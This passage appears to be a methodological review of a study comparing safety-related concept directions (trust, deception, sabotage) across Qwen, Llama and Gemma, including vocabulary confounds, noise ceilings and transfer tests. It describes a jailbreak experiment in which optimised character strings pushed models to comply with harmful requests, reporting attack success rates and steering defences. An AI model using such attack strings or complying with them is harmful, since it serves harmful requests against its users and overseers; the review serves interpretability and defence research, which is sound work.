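Each concept has a profile made up of its cosine similarities with the other 1,035 concepts. The team correlated each concept's profile between models and averaged the result over the three pairs of models. The median Spearman correlation was 0.987, and 90% of concepts scored above 0.967. Procedural concepts such as finding an exact closed-form solution (0.868) had the lowest correlations, while dispositions such as active listening scored above 0.994.

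### What the study controls for

The team also scored each profile separately, because an overall correlation could hide concepts that the models arrange differently. They compared the full matrices by Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation and the size of the differences between cosines. They did this at matching depths throughout the middle third of each model, so the agreement doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer.

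They also grouped Qwen's directions into families and checked whether each family's members were also close together in other models. The family for warmth and care had a mean cosine of 0.65 in Qwen, 0.60 in Llama and 0.64 in Gemma, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size.

Sampling noise adds only about 0.3% to the squared length of a direction built from all the stories. This estimate comes from comparing directions built from two separate halves of the stories, which had a cosine of 0.994–0.995. With eight stories per side, independent estimates of a direction had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47, but the directions still classified new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93.

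The directions also work within each model. The team searched samples of 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages for the texts that scored highest on each direction, and another language model judged whether they expressed the concept. Every direction had at least one confirmed example in every model, and about half of the top-ranked texts passed. This test measures how often the top-ranked texts express the concept, but not how many examples the directions miss.

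At each model's best steering setting, a judge's combined rating for concept expression, relevance and fluency averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2. A jailbreak test added a control, which was steering with random directions. The team optimised strings of characters to make each model comply with harmful requests, attached them to the requests, then steered with the five safety-related directions that the strings had shifted most.

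| Model | Mean harmfulness (0–1) with the attack | After steering | After random steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Llama | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gemma | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Steering clearly worked in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma, the attack produced little harm even without steering, so the test could hardly show an effect.

### How much the words alone explain

Matching the stories cancels out much of the topic vocabulary, but the two sides still use different words. In English, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. For a typical pair, a classifier using only word frequencies separated the two sides with an AUROC of 0.986.

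The team tested whether the directions depend on a few such words. In ten pairs, they replaced the 60 most distinctive words with generic nouns. Eight of the ten recomputed Qwen directions had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals. Directions built without one language also classified stories in that language almost perfectly, so they can't depend only on the words of particular languages. They could still depend on the meanings of individual words, such as words of apology in any language.

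Neither test shows how well word frequencies would reproduce the arrangement of the 1,036 concepts. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, made a similar comparison for mathematical concepts in four models, using a graph of definitions that links each kind of object to the more general kinds it belongs to. Texts about one concept scored higher on another concept's direction when the two were closer in the graph. Directions built from word frequencies showed the same pattern. After Gangloff regressed out their contribution, the models' scores no longer depended on closeness in the graph.

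The models still represented more than word frequencies. In Gangloff's study, neither kind of direction showed which of two concepts includes the other. But a probe on the activations could detect whether a mathematical object was an instance of a concept, with AUROCs of about 0.85 and 0.98 in the two models tested.

The baseline matters here because Scherbakov and colleagues averaged activations over tokens. When Gangloff did the same, even the input embeddings, which a model looks up before any processing, separated concepts with an AUROC of at least 0.90. The missing analysis would build a direction for each of the 1,036 pairs from word frequencies, compute the cosines between these directions, and correlate each concept's profile of cosines with its profile in each model. If those correlations came close to 0.987 and little agreement between models remained after regressing out word frequencies,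 the result would be evidence only that the models respond similarly to vocabulary. Much lower correlations would strengthen the case for shared concepts.

### The same stories for every model

All three models processed the same stories. With 1,000 stories per side, sampling error is too small to explain the agreement. But both halves of the dataset use the same generators, genres and pair descriptions, so any recurring pattern in the generators' writing affects both halves and all three models.

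Changing the generator noticeably changes the directions. Within one model, directions from the two generators' stories had a median cosine of about 0.87. Each generator supplied 500 stories per side, the same number as each half in the split that gave 0.994–0.995. If each direction combines a shared component with a generator-specific one, and the two generator-specific components are equal in size, the generator's contribution is about 15% of the shared component's squared length. That is more than 20 times the sampling noise at this number of stories.

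The public dataset can be used to measure how the choice of stories affects the geometry. One model's directions could come from Qwen3-235B's stories and another's from DeepSeek's. Comparing a single model's directions across the two sets of stories would provide a benchmark. If Qwen's and Llama's directions are more similar on the same stories than Qwen's own directions are across the two sets, the choice of stories matters more than the choice of model. In Jeong's study of emotions, changing the extraction procedure had a larger effect of this kind.

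A replication gives some reason to expect the broad arrangement to survive. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated an earlier study of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Gemma 2 27B and 205,200 new stories. The largest component explained 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in the original. The axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81. The arousal axis matched only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions included, so the paper doesn't count it as replicated. Claude wrote the new stories, so this test doesn't remove the influence of the generator.

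### What 0.987 leaves open within a class

A correlation of 0.987 over 1,035 cosines can coexist with complete disagreement about close neighbours. Suppose that two models order all the other concepts identically, except that the order of the nearest 100 is random in one model. The expected Spearman correlation is

1 − (100³ − 100)/(1,035³ − 1,035) ≈ 0.999.

The models could share even less and still produce the reported median. If they agreed only on how to sort the 1,035 concepts into nine bands of 115, from most to least similar, and ordered the concepts within each band at random, the expected correlation would be 1 − (115² − 1)/(1,035² − 1), or 0.988.

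The real models probably share more than that, but the score depends mostly on broad distinctions because of how the directions are arranged. In Qwen, six independent components account for 64% of the directions' total squared length. The sum of the squared cosines depends on the squares of these shares, so the six components account for at least 90% of it. The team found the same six in all three models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between the concepts' positions along them. The largest separates cooperation and trust from sabotage and exploitation. These correlations are good evidence that the models share a broad arrangement, but a distinction between two kinds of deception could lie mostly in the remaining 36% of the squared length.

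The order within each pair also matters. "Earning trust vs breaking trust" points towards the good end of the largest component, and "exploitation vs mutual respect" points towards the bad end. The signs of many cosines can therefore match across two models merely because both models represent the same side of each pair as good. Reversing the directions that point towards the bad end would remove this source of agreement.

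The classes average seven pairs each, so fewer than 1% of the 536,130 cosines join two concepts from the same class. A separate correlation within each class would show whether the models agree on finer distinctions. The class for truthfulness and deception has 171 cosines, which is plenty for such a test. Sampling noise shouldn't prevent it, since Scherbakov and colleagues found that each concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the estimated error in its direction.

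If the correlations within classes were also above 0.9, one model could serve as a proxy for another on much finer questions. If they were around 0.3, the proxy claim would hold only for broad families of concepts, and a researcher studying kinds of deception would have to examine each model.

### Significance and the noise ceiling

The 536,130 cosines come from only 1,036 directions, so they aren't independent. A correlation of 0.987 would almost certainly exceed every correlation obtained by shuffling the concept labels, but that would show only that some relation exists, which was never in serious doubt.

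Shuffling labels only within classes is more informative. If the correlation hardly fell, the agreement would mostly be about classes rather than individual concepts. To estimate precision, researchers can resample whole concepts, as Gangloff did. Gangloff's AUROC of 0.55, from 520 pairs of mathematical concepts, had a wide 95% interval (0.43 to 0.66) because the pairs came from only 97 concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues would do better to resample whole classes, since some of their concepts are near-duplicates, such as warmth and empathy, which have a cosine of 0.943 in Qwen.

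A noise ceiling for the 0.987 would come from correlating each concept's profiles from the two halves within one model. The cosine of 0.994–0.995 between halves doesn't provide this ceiling because it compares directions rather than profiles. The published numbers allow a rough estimate. Given that the cosines in Qwen have a variance of about 0.09, the ceiling is about 0.994 if the noise spreads evenly over ten directions that the concepts also use, and about 0.999 if it spreads over a hundred. The typical concept is therefore close to the ceiling, but the lowest-scoring ones, at 0.87 to 0.90, probably differ between models unless their estimates are unusually noisy.

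Repeating the analysis on 1,036 pairs about cooking or sport would provide a baseline. If those pairs also scored 0.987, the agreement would not be specific to safety. Chat training is unlikely to explain the agreement. In Qwen, the base model's directions had a mean cosine of 0.962 with the instruct model's, even though the prompt formats also differed.

### Carrying the directions to another model

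The study tested detection and steering only with each model's own directions, not with directions transferred from another model. The 1,036 directions would make a transfer test easy to set up. A researcher could fit a rotation between Qwen and Llama on the directions from most classes, then use it to map the remaining directions from one model to the other.

The test concepts must be absent from the fitting set, because a rotation with thousands of dimensions can very closely match the pairs it was fitted on. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) therefore fits its rotation on five emotions, tests it on the sixth, and repeats the procedure with shuffled labels. Murphy and Brostow never split words with the same stem between the two sets. The equivalent precaution for safety concepts is to hold out whole classes,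 so that predicting empathy with a rotation fitted on warmth doesn't count as a success.

The next test should use the carried directions to classify stories and real conversations in the new model and to steer it, and compare the results with those from the model's own directions and from random ones. If the carried directions kept at least 80% of the above-chance AUROC on held-out classes, they would meet the threshold for detection transfer in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. For steering transfer, they would need to keep the same share of the steering effect, with equal side effects.

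The 81–91% that transferred probes kept in that paper may not apply here, because Scherbakov and colleagues used plain differences of means. That method reached AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.89, while the paper's probes, which accounted for variation within each class, reached 0.96 to 0.98 in their own models.

### Behaviour despite similar geometry

The jailbreak experiment gives some reason to doubt that similar geometry means similar behaviour. On one set of harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time against Qwen, 38% against Llama and 10% against Gemma. Of the ten concept directions that the attacks shifted most in Qwen, none was among the top ten in Llama and only three were among the top ten in Gemma.

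This comparison is imperfect because the attack strings differed between models and near-duplicate concepts could replace one another in the lists. Jeong found a similar mismatch without attacks. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had opposite profiles on two measures of compliance, but their emotion matrices correlated at 0.81.

A fair test of whether the models behave alike would be to give them all the same harmful and harmless requests and measure how often they agree on which to refuse. Agreement well above what their overall refusal rates predict would be evidence that they do. The stories can't provide this evidence, because the models only read about characters who lie or refuse.

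### Verdict on the four claims

The proxy conclusion is reasonable for mapping broad families of concepts in these three models, but it doesn't justify using a deception probe in a new model without testing the probe there.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Matching geometry | Well supported for the broad arrangement of these concepts when the models process the same stories. Unproven for distinctions within a class and for structure beyond vocabulary. |
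| Detection transfer | Untested. Results from related models make it likely for some concepts, but not for any particular one. |
| Steering transfer | Untested. Steering works within Qwen and Llama, but directions carried between related models have lost anywhere from a little to more than half of their effect. |
| Matching behaviour | Unsupported. The models differed widely in how often attacks succeeded, though no experiment compared their refusals on identical attacks. |
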